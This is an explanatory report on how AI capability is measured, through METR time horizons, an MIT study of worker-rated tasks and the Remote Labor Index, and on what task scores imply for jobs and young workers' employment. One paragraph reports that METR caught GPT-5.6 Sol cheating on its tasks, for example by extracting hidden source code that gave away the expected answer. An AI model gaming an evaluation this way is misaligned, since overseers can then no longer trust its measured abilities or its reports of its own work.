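Pass rates from two benchmarks can't be compared directly, because each rate depends on the tasks in its benchmark. To get a scale that works across benchmarks, METR, the non-profit that ran the trials of AI with open-source developers, measures a task's difficulty by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR's measure of a model's ability, the time horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

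The measure assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. That holds for METR's software tasks, but two studies of broader work found that task length made little or no difference.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method. The suite of tasks that METR released in January 2026 has 228 of them, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. The calculation has four steps:

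1. METR pays professionals to do each task as fast as they can, with the same instructions as the AI. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs 2 hours and another 8, the task counts as 4 hours (√(2 × 8)).
2. An AI agent attempts each task several times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
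4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t the human time for the task, h the 50% horizon, and β the steepness of the curve. Rearranging it gives the horizon for any other success rate:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.6, h is about 12 hours and β is about 0.6. The curve therefore predicts success on 82% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. The 80% horizon, the task length at which predicted success is 80%, is only about 70 minutes.

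The hours measure a task's difficulty, not how long the AI works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that when agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

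METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, because they come to each task without background knowledge. Someone who knows the project would often be faster, so a two-hour task in the suite may take an experienced employee less time. An eight-hour horizon is therefore not the same as a working day in someone's job.

### The latest horizons

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about 50 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists later values from METR's data file as of October 2026. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

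| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1 to 12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version, April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5 to 55.1) | 3.1 hours |

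For models released since 2023, these data give a doubling time of about 129 days, with a confidence interval from 104 to 158.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's results on 20 November with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year.

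Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. In one, they designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so a design can presumably clear the bar without being useful to METR's staff. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

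### Why the newest models are hard to measure

Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR (2026) had timed people on only five when it released the suite in January. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of all the tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time.

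Because there is so little data on long tasks, the estimated horizon depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. In a March 2026 analysis, METR (2026) changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Leaving out the public tasks lowered the same model's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because this removed a few machine-learning tasks on which it had done well.

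Errors in the human times can make horizons too high or too low. METR estimates that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are the most likely to be overestimates, and correcting for this might cut the best models' horizons by about 30%. But METR counts only successful human attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for the failed ones raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this reanalysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not affect how fast they grow.

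Nguyen and Fithian question whether multiplying the time horizon by the same factor always means the same amount of progress. In their reanalysis of 26 AI models, tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

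Cheating can make a model's time horizon unreliable. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules more often than any public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

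Some critics accept the measurements but doubt that they carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that METR-style estimates of the horizon at 80% success are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He extrapolated those estimates from another capability index rather than using METR's own measurements, so the exact ratios are weak evidence. But OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original suite. One reason to expect this, according to a METR researcher's January 2026 note on the measure's limits, is that all of METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months require collaboration.

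### Thousands of tasks rated by workers

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a study from the research group MIT FutureTech, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026, revised in July) applied the same kind of curve to a much wider range of work. They had GPT-4 pick out the O*NET tasks on which a language model would save at least 10% of the time. They then wrote one or two concrete examples for each of 6,648 such tasks and gave each example to 5 of 41 models.

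People with experience of the work checked that the examples were realistic and reported how long each would take. They also rated more than 60,000 model answers from 1 to 9, based on how a manager would see them. A rating of 1 to 3 means someone would have to redo much or all of the work, 4 to 6 means the answer is useful after editing, and 7 or higher means it is usable without edits. The study's main definition of success is a rating of 7 or higher.

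| Lowest rating that counts as success | Meaning | Success rate | Change in log-odds when the task is ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Minimally sufficient | 60.0% | −0.27 |
| 8 | As good as an average worker's | 49.7% | −0.26 |
| 9 | Better than an average worker's | 27.0% | −0.21 |

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 0 corresponds to 50%. For a rating of at least 7, the fitted curve is

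log-odds = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(T)

where T is the human time. For a task of 90 minutes, that gives 1.02 − 0.27 × 1.95 = 0.49, or a 62% chance of success. For a task of 900 minutes (15 hours), it gives 0.22, or 56%.

The formula gives no unit for T, but only minutes fit the data. The curve reaches the average success rate of 60% at T = 189. Most of the tasks take people between one and ten hours, a range that includes 189 minutes but not 189 hours.

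### What a flat curve implies

When Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's 2025 data in the same way, they got a slope of −1.08, four times as steep. At that slope, making a task ten times as long would reduce a 62% success rate to 36%, rather than 56%.

The slope determines how sudden progress feels to workers. If the curve is steep, AI almost always passes short tasks and almost always fails long ones at any given time. As models improve, tasks of a given length quickly go from almost always failing to almost always passing, which Mertens and colleagues call a "crashing wave". If the curve is flat, AI is moderately good at tasks of all lengths, and each new model raises the success rate by a few points at every length, like a rising tide.

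The study's data show the second pattern. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% to 70%. The curve for 2025 models runs almost parallel to the curve for 2023 and 2024 models, so success rates rose about equally on short and long tasks. Overall, the success rate rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

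With a slope of −1.08 and a doubling time of 129 days, AI's success rate on a task would rise from 20% to 80% in about three years. At the pace in the MIT data, the same rise would take almost eight years.

A flat curve also makes the horizon a poor summary. The fitted curve crosses 50% at about 100 hours, near the long end of the range of tasks, and 80% at less than three seconds, shorter than any of them. Small gains in success produce large gains in the horizon. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the horizon doubles every 2.7 months, faster than METR's, but each doubling takes only about a two-point rise in the success rate (from 50% to 52%), compared with eight points on the steeper slope. They therefore prefer to report the change in success rates.

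### Differences between job families

| Job family | Ratings | Success rate | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 600 | 49.8% | 0.07 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Computer and mathematical | 5,755 | 55.6% | −0.29 |
| Business and financial operations | 5,925 | 55.6% | −0.18 |
| Management | 6,510 | 56.0% | −0.28 |
| Office and administrative support | 5,680 | 63.9% | −0.14 |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 920 | 69.0% | 0.06 (not distinguishable from zero) |

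Of the 22 families, legal work had the lowest success rate and repair work the highest, at 69%. The repair figure covers only tasks in which text plays a meaningful part, so it does not show how often AI could fix a broken machine. Estimates of how success changes with task length are very uncertain for small families. Legal work had 600 ratings, so its success rate could fall with length as steeply as computing's, or it could rise.

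### Project length on the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index provides a separate test because professionals reported how long each of its freelance projects took them. In July 2026, Center for AI Safety researchers grouped the projects by human time and found that AI success was flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. They concluded that time horizons do not suit the index and kept the automation rate as its main measure.

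Human working time can be a misleading measure of how difficult a task is for AI. Transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game are quick for a skilled person, but the models tested couldn't do them. Coding and some digital art take a person hours, but the models finished them in minutes.

The test is less precise than the MIT study because the models passed few projects. Even the best model, Claude Fable 5, passed only about 38, spread over the whole range of lengths. With so few passes, the test could miss a gentle decline in success rate as projects get longer, but it would probably have detected one as steep as METR's.

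### Why the studies disagree

A lenient pass mark does not explain why the MIT curve is flat, though it might explain why the success rates are high. Raising the mark from 7 to 9 cuts the success rate by more than half and makes the slope slightly flatter. The Remote Labor Index has a much stricter standard and very low pass rates, and its curve is also flat.

A worker judging a text may overlook the kind of mistake that would make a program fail its tests. Since longer tasks leave more room for mistakes, this leniency would make success rates fall less steeply as tasks get longer. But human judges are not always more lenient than tests. METR found that agents' scores on software work dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole, and the evaluators of the Remote Labor Index fail most projects.

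GPT-4 filtered out tasks on which a language model would be of little use, which must have raised the MIT success rates. This filtering would also flatten the curve if it removed a larger share of the long, difficult tasks than of the short ones, but the study does not test this. METR's suite includes tasks that take people only seconds, and MIT's has almost none. When Mertens and colleagues dropped the shortest tasks from METR's data, the slope changed only from −1.08 to −0.99.

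Workers in the MIT survey estimated how long tasks take, and random errors in such estimates flatten a curve plotted against them. The typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole gap, but METR's figures for its own experts imply a typical error of about a factor of two.

The METR and MIT results probably differ mainly because the studies used different kinds of task. METR looks for tasks that nobody could split into independent pieces, such as debugging a system in which each fix reveals a new problem. A longer task of this kind has more steps that depend on earlier ones, so there are more ways to fail. In the MIT study, the prompt contained all the necessary information, and the models had to answer in no more than 700 words. A report may take a person ten hours because they spend most of that time collecting facts that the model was given in the prompt.

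The form of the work seems to matter more than its subject. The MIT slope is only −0.29 even in the computer and mathematical family, the same field METR's tasks come from. Neither result is wrong, but METR's horizon applies to long chains of connected steps with a checkable result, while the MIT success rate applies to written answers produced from a complete brief.

### The projection for 2030

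Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 the best models will produce minimally sufficient work on 88% to 97% of the text-based tasks in their data, depending on task length. The projected range is 85% to 96% for work as good as an average employee's and 78% to 91% for work better than that.

The projection assumes that the log-odds of success keep rising linearly. With a slope of 0.27, a horizon that doubles every 2.7 months raises the log-odds by about 0.36 a year. The median task had a 56.6% chance of success in mid-2024, which is a log-odds of 0.27. Six years of gains add 2.17, bringing the total to 2.44, or a 92% chance of success.

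The line is based on five quarters of data, and the calculation assumes that the pace and the slope stay the same for several more years. Mertens and colleagues describe the result as a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow. But the newest models in the study date from the third quarter of 2025 and predate every model in the table of METR horizons above. METR's estimate for the best models has since risen from a little over two hours, for GPT-5, to about a working week, so progress on the MIT tasks may also have been faster than the trend.

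The highest approval rate a model can reach depends on the judges as well as the model. A logistic curve can rise towards 100%, but METR's review of merged human fixes showed that experienced people do not approve all competent work. If the workers in the MIT survey would also reject some of their colleagues' answers, even a model as good as those colleagues might never reach 97%.

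## From task scores to claims about jobs

An AI system that can do 60% of an occupation's tasks on a benchmark can automate 60% of the job only if the tasks take equal amounts of time, an error in one task does no harm to the others, and employers leave the rest of the job as it was. Jobs rarely meet these conditions, so a task score can overstate or understate how much of a job AI could take over.

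### Errors, hours and exceptions

Suppose a job has ten steps, each of which relies on the one before, and AI does each step correctly 90% of the time. It would score 90% on a benchmark that tested the steps separately. If the errors are independent, it would get all ten steps right in 0.9¹⁰ of cases, or about 35%. To complete the whole job 90% of the time, it would have to get each step right about 99% of the time.

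The 35% figure depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. If all the errors fell in the same difficult cases, AI would complete 90% of cases, and if no two errors fell in the same case, it would complete none. An agent may also catch its own mistakes. *Real AI Agents and Real Work*, a One Useful Thing newsletter post prompted by the release of GDPval, attributes much of the recent progress of agents to models that correct themselves, so that one mistake no longer ruins a long task. If an agent corrected half of its errors along the way, each step would succeed 95% of the time and all ten about 60% of the time.

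A different calculation applies when AI speeds up part of a job and a person does the rest:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If AI makes a share p of working time s times as fast, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. For example, if AI makes 60% of a worker's time ten times as fast, the whole job becomes 1 / (0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2 times as fast. In a 40-hour week, 24 hours of work shrink to 2.4, but the other 16 hours remain. Even if AI did its part instantly, the worker would be only 2.5 times as fast. The formula also leaves out the time spent reviewing and redoing AI's work, which used up most of the saving in the GDPval estimates.

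The formula requires a share of hours, and a share of tasks or cases can be a poor substitute. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating governance reviews in organisations, points out that a success rate on routine cases does not show whether the remaining cases cost more than average. If an accounts office has 80 routine invoices that take 5 minutes each and 20 disputed ones that take 40 minutes each, AI that handles every routine invoice covers 80% of the cases but only a third of the work (400 of 1,200 minutes). The office may use the freed hours for other projects, so even a correct estimate of the work saved does not show how many jobs will be lost.

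### When the remaining tasks become more valuable

The discussion so far has assumed that the tasks AI does not do stay the same. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) drops that assumption. It builds on Michael Kremer's 1993 theory of production, named after the faulty rubber seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Such models multiply the qualities of the tasks together, so one badly done task spoils the whole product.

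*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay in Alex Imas's newsletter, works through the model. A worker has h hours to spread over n tasks, and the quality of each task is a times the hours spent on it. Before automation, the worker gives each task the same time, and output is

(a × h / n)ⁿ

If the firm automates k of the tasks at quality θ, the worker spreads the same hours over the other n − k tasks, and output becomes

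θᵏ × (a × h / (n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

A worker splits a 40-hour week equally among five tasks, and output is the product of the quality of each task. If eight hours' work on a task has a quality of 1, output is 1. If AI takes over two tasks at the same quality, the worker can spend 13.3 hours on each of the other three. Their quality rises to 1.67, and output rises to 1.67³, or about 4.6. Output would not fall even if AI did its two tasks slightly less than half as well as the worker had. Gans and Goldfarb call this gain from concentrating on fewer tasks the focus mechanism.

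In the model, automating 40% of the tasks in this job makes the worker much more productive and may raise their earnings, because each remaining task now affects the value of a larger output. Counting tasks alone would imply that 40% of the job has gone. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices that simply add up tasks overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another. They also find that automating one task changes the return to automating the others, so firms may adopt AI for several tasks at once or for none.

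The size of the gain depends on the generous assumption that quality keeps rising in proportion to time. A lawyer who spends twice as long on a negotiation is unlikely to get a result twice as good. If quality rose only with the square root of the hours, output in the example would still grow, but to 2.15 instead of 4.6.

### Demand and the last task

Higher productivity does not settle how many workers a firm needs, because that also depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Economists measure this by the elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of 0.5, a small price cut of 1% raises sales by about 0.5%. Suppose labour is a firm's only cost, the firm passes on all its savings, and the elasticity stays constant. The amount of labour it needs then changes by a factor of

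(speed-up)^(elasticity − 1)

For the worker who became 2.2 times as fast, the firm needs 32% fewer hours of work if the elasticity is 0.5 and 47% more if it is 1.5.

In May 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that if AI automated 90% of a job, everyone would do the other 10%. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans uses this remark to ask when the last tenth becomes a better job and when it becomes a smaller one. If lawyers spend all their time on the last tenth, each can handle up to ten times as many cases, so demand would have to grow by the same factor to keep every lawyer busy on the same kind of work. Lawyers could spend some of the freed hours working more carefully on each case, which is how the focus mechanism would help.

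The number of tasks left also affects a firm's decision to automate. In an example from the essay in Imas's newsletter, automating one task costs $10 million. The firm saves the worker's whole salary if that is the only task left, but has to keep paying the worker if 19 other tasks still need a person. Long-haul truck drivers, whose job is mostly driving, may therefore be at greater risk than management consultants, whose many tasks depend on one another, even though consultants score higher on exposure to language models. By the same reasoning, a worker's pay could rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse when it takes over the last one.

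This prediction comes from a model and is hard to test with existing task lists because the number of tasks in a job depends on who writes the list. O*NET has 22 task statements for lawyers, while the bar examiners' list has 179.

Two firms can also make different choices about the same task, even though the AI system's benchmark score is the same for both. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) models a firm that compares the full cost of a person and an AI system, including the risk of errors, legal trouble and damage to its reputation. The firm spreads the cost of developing the system over every use. A development cost of $1 million adds $10 to each use for a firm that uses the system 100,000 times, but $1,000 for a firm that uses it 1,000 times.

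### Why the order of steps matters

The O-ring model still treats tasks as separate items that AI does or does not take over. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) arrange a job's steps in the order people do them. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. In an "AI chain", AI does several neighbouring steps in a row and a person checks only the last one. If the result fails the check, AI repeats the whole chain.

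They give an example with three steps. The figures below are in units of a worker's time, and the expected time when using AI is the time one check takes divided by the chance of success.

| Step | By hand | Checking one AI attempt | AI's success rate | Expected cost with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If the firm assigns each step separately, the fastest plan is for a person to do steps 1 and 2 and for AI to do step 3, which takes an expected 25 + 6 + 4.4, or 35.4, units of time. If AI does all three in a chain, it succeeds only 26% of the time (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9). But each attempt needs only one check of 4 units, so the expected time is 4 / 0.2565, or 15.6 units. The chain takes less than half as long even though AI usually gets step 2 wrong. Step 2 would count as beyond AI on a benchmark, so here the task score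 understates how much a firm would automate.

The result depends on a final check that takes little effort and catches every error. Demirer and colleagues assume that checking a finished report takes the same effort whether AI wrote only the report or also ran the analysis behind it. In practice, someone reading the report may not notice that AI used the wrong data. The chain in the example would still take less effort if its check took twice as long as a check of step 3 alone, but not if it took two and a half times as long. The model does not include errors that the check misses.

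The order of steps can matter even when the steps are identical. In another example, a job has two steps that AI does fairly well (8 units by hand, 6 to check, 70% success) and two that it does badly (6 by hand, 3.5 to check, 30% success). If the good and bad steps alternate, doing everything by hand takes the fewest units, 28. If the two good steps are next to each other, AI can do both before a single check. That takes 6 / 0.49, or 12.2 units, instead of 16 by hand, and the total falls to 24.2. Half of the steps suit AI in both cases, but a firm would use AI for them only when they are adjacent.

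Steady progress in AI can also have sudden effects when steps are chained. In a two-step example, better AI makes no difference until the firm starts using it for the easier step. Further improvements then save less and less time, until AI becomes reliable enough to chain both steps and the savings jump. A five-point rise on a benchmark could therefore lead one firm to reorganise a department while having no effect at another.

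Demirer and colleagues needed the order of people's tasks to test the model, but O*NET does not record it. They had a language model order each occupation's tasks, and they also used a catalogue in which practitioners had set out business processes step by step. In both, the steps for which people use AI, according to the Anthropic Economic Index, were next to each other more often than would be expected by chance. When similar steps appeared in different workflows, people were more likely to use AI for a step if they also used it for the neighbouring ones. Among workflows with the same share of exposed steps, AI did a smaller share of all steps when the exposed ones were scattered.

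These patterns fit the model, but the usage data do not show whether a single request covered several steps. The clustering could also arise because some parts of a job use software or files that are easier to share with a chatbot.

### Redrawing jobs

Over a longer period, firms can also change who does which tasks. In the model of Demirer and colleagues, a worker's hourly pay reflects all the skills the job needs, even during hours that use few of them. In their example, a university pays a professor's rate for the minutes spent wiping the board, but finding a cleaner in the middle of a lecture would cost more.

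A made-up lettings firm illustrates how AI can shift that balance. Negotiating a lease takes 2 hours at skill level 3, and preparing the documents takes 4 hours at skill level 1. A job's hourly pay equals the sum of the skill levels of its tasks. Employing one person to do both tasks costs (3 + 1) × (2 + 4) = 24. If two people share the work and the negotiator spends 2 hours briefing the clerk, the cost is 3 × (2 + 2) + 1 × 4 = 16. The table shows what happens when AI prepares the documents and a person checks them in half an hour.

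| Situation | One combined job | Two separate jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI, 2-hour briefing | 24 | 16 |
| AI prepares documents, 2-hour briefing | 10 | 12.5 |
| AI prepares documents and shortens the briefing to 1 hour | 10 | 9.5 |

In the second row, the firm would abolish the clerk's job and have the negotiator check the documents. In the third row, it would keep the two jobs separate, though the clerk's job would be much smaller. Demirer and colleagues therefore make no general prediction about whether AI will make jobs broader or narrower.

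In an example from Gans, hospitals face a similar choice if AI reads scans. A hospital could have radiologists spend their time advising other doctors and monitoring the AI system, or create a specialist job for the monitoring. A study that kept the old definition of a radiologist would miss either change. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that AI can reorganise jobs without automating any task, just by reducing the information that people lose when they pass work to one another. He also finds that an employer can preserve a senior job while eliminating a junior one that used to include the automated task.

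### Whether AI takes the expert or the routine tasks

Two occupations may lose the same share of tasks to automation and still change in opposite ways. In The Last Ten Per Cent, Gans describes a framework by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, who ask whether the automated tasks needed more or less expertise than the rest of the job.

When software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the clerk is left with unusual cases, problem-solving and clients. The job becomes harder, fewer people qualify for it, and pay may rise while employment falls. In another occupation, technology may take over the most demanding task, such as a difficult diagnosis. More people can then do the job, so employment may rise while pay falls.

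This makes "exposed" an ambiguous label for workers. Two occupations could each have half their tasks exposed, yet pay could rise and jobs decline in one while pay falls and jobs increase in the other. The framework also explains why wages alone are a poor measure of harm, since average pay can rise because the less qualified workers have left.

A task that is routine in one occupation may require expertise in another, so a rater cannot classify it from a description that leaves out the rest of the job. Payroll data can also miss changes in a person's work. Gans gives the example of a software engineer who uses AI for documentation and support requests, then spends the time saved improving a tool he enjoys working on. His pay and recorded hours may stay the same although his work has changed considerably.

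### Can an occupation be broken into tasks?

All these models assume that a job consists of tasks, even if the tasks interact. Eloundou and colleagues questioned this assumption in their 2023 paper. According to Lund and colleagues, the paper said it was unclear whether an occupation can be broken down entirely into tasks, and whether a task list leaves out skills that competent work requires but nobody writes down. Eloundou and colleagues wrote that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if the breakdown does not represent how people do most of their work.

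A nurse, for example, may be doing something else when she notices that a patient seems different from yesterday. This is part of nursing, but it has no start, finish or work product. Lund and colleagues add that O*NET has no separate category for data workers, whose labelling and rating help to train AI models, so it is missing some occupations as well as some of the work within occupations.

Defenders of task scores can reply that a score can be useful without measuring the whole job. If the same method rates every occupation, the scores may rank occupations by how much AI is likely to matter to them, and repeated measurements may track change. Gans takes this view and treats exposure as a guide to where researchers should look. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* presents its index as a sign of where pressure from AI may concentrate, and warns that the index does not predict net employment.

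The reply works only if occupations have similar amounts of unlisted work, or if that work at least does not change their ranking. That is plausible when comparing translators with roofers, but much less so when comparing accountants with their managers. Lund and colleagues link the raters' disagreement over supervisors to the judgement and relationships that task lists leave out. Tracking also needs a stable method, but scores have varied widely between raters.

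### Exposure scores and unemployment

Employment data offer another way to judge the ranking. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, compared scores from a decade of studies with 2010–2020 records from US unemployment offices. They defined unemployment risk as the share of an occupation's workers in a state who receive unemployment benefits in a given month.

The scores were only weakly correlated. On average, one explained 11% of the variation in another across occupations, and some pairs ranked occupations in opposite ways. No single score predicted unemployment risk well. The best, from Arntz and colleagues, explained 10.7% of the variation, while Frey and Osborne's explained 0.1%.

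A statistical model combining a dozen scores did better, explaining 29.8%. Education, skills, state, year and season together explained 57.4%, and adding the scores raised this to 75.5%. Frank and colleagues interpret the 18-point increase as evidence that technology contributes to unemployment, but do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

Part of the improvement may arise simply because the scores identify occupation groups. The unemployment records cover only 22 broad groups, and each group keeps the same scores in every month and state, so a dozen scores together can act as a label for each group. Construction workers claim benefits more often than programmers for many reasons unrelated to AI, and some of that difference would be counted as evidence that the scores work. The data also end two years before ChatGPT, so they cannot show whether the scores predict the effects of language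 models. In the combined model, greater exposure to language models went with slightly lower unemployment risk.

### Young workers since 2022

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used more recent data, from the payroll company ADP. Their main sample has between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month and runs to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by the 2023 GPT-4 beta scores and followed employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

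The study found no widespread job loss. Employment rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 35 to 49, it rose by about 10% in the two most exposed groups.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was thus 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), compared with 15% lower in July 2025. The gap came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, rather than from more of them losing or leaving jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge from books and courses but assists people who have knowledge from experience.

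How people use AI also mattered. Using Anthropic's data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated automating use, in which Claude does a task for someone, from assisting use, in which it helps the person do it. For the youngest workers, employment growth was about 10 percentage points weaker for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's share of automating use, and this effect shrank with age. Occupations with more assisting use had no such decline, and the oldest workers in them did slightly better.

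Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) show the same contrast, but they come from the same laboratory and the same payroll company, so they are not independent confirmation.

The table compares employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most and least exposed to AI. It also shows how the gap changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for other differences between occupations. They do not claim that AI caused the gap.

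| Differences allowed for | Gap in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Allowing for interest rates hardly changes the gap, but allowing for education halves it, and the remainder could be due to chance. Graduates may have had a hard time for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may affect them most because it can do the work their education prepared them for. The data do not show which explanation is correct. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records.

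### Studies that found little effect

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, dispute the timing. Unemployment risk in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, and levelled off after its release. The rise closely followed the Federal Reserve's interest rate. Once they accounted for the interest rate, exposure after ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing more. In millions of LinkedIn profiles, they found that graduates from 2021 onwards were less likely than earlier graduates to start in exposed jobs, a gap that also opened before ChatGPT.

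This is good evidence that something other than ChatGPT started the decline. It is weaker evidence about what has happened since, because the unemployment records end in October 2025 and the job data in December 2024. The Stanford gap grew by four points between July 2025 and June 2026. Unemployment records also miss many young people who have never had a job and so cannot claim benefits. Employers could be hiring fewer beginners, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, even if exposed workers in general are no more likely to lose their jobs.

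Other researchers have also found mixed results. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary, the Budget Lab at Yale found little relationship between exposure and total employment in the US government's monthly household survey. Lund and colleagues cite a study by Dominski and Lee, who used the same survey with an exposure index that they updated as AI improved and found lower employment in more exposed occupations. Lambert and Schindler found that employers hired fewer junior workers for exposed jobs, but that remote work could explain the pattern. In the Stanford data, however, allowing for their measure of remote work reduced the gap by less than three points. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that other studies have found less hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the United States and the United Kingdom.

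Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern by age in Denmark, but it was no stronger in firms that encouraged their staff to use AI. In the United States, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply in firms that adopted AI compared with firms that did not. Both comparisons are weakened by a problem Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out: firms choose whether to adopt AI and may differ in other ways that affect hiring.

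A randomised experiment that Frank and colleagues cite avoids that problem, though it measures hiring plans instead of actual hiring. Employers in the experiment underestimated how much white-collar work AI could automate. When the researchers showed them evidence of what AI could do, they raised their estimates but did not change their hiring plans to match. They expected higher productivity, new roles and more spending on training.

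## Testing AI in a whole job

Payroll records can show that an occupation is losing young workers, but finding out whether an AI system could fill a particular position requires giving it that position or something close to it. Some employers have given AI the work their own staff do and judged the results as they would judge a colleague's. Other researchers have had an agent work for a day in a simulated workplace with email, a clock and colleagues who make requests.

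### One researcher's own work

In February 2026, Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, chose three tasks that he or his colleagues had done and spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get an AI agent to complete each one. An attempt counted as a success if Ho would have used the result. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes three failures and gives his forecasts.

| Task | What the AI produced | When Ho expects a 50% chance of success |
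|---|---|---|
| Rebuild a web page on which readers can run an economic model with more than 40 parameters | Claude Code built a working page, but many of its predictions were wrong and some features were missing | Late 2027 |
| Write a newsletter article about survey results that Ho supplied | Claude Opus 4.5's article had so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
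| Copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text to one site but made up the footnotes | Mid-2028 |

Ho's own drafts usually get many comments from colleagues, so he gave Claude about forty comments on the article over two rounds. Claude added the missing graphs and links, but new errors appeared.

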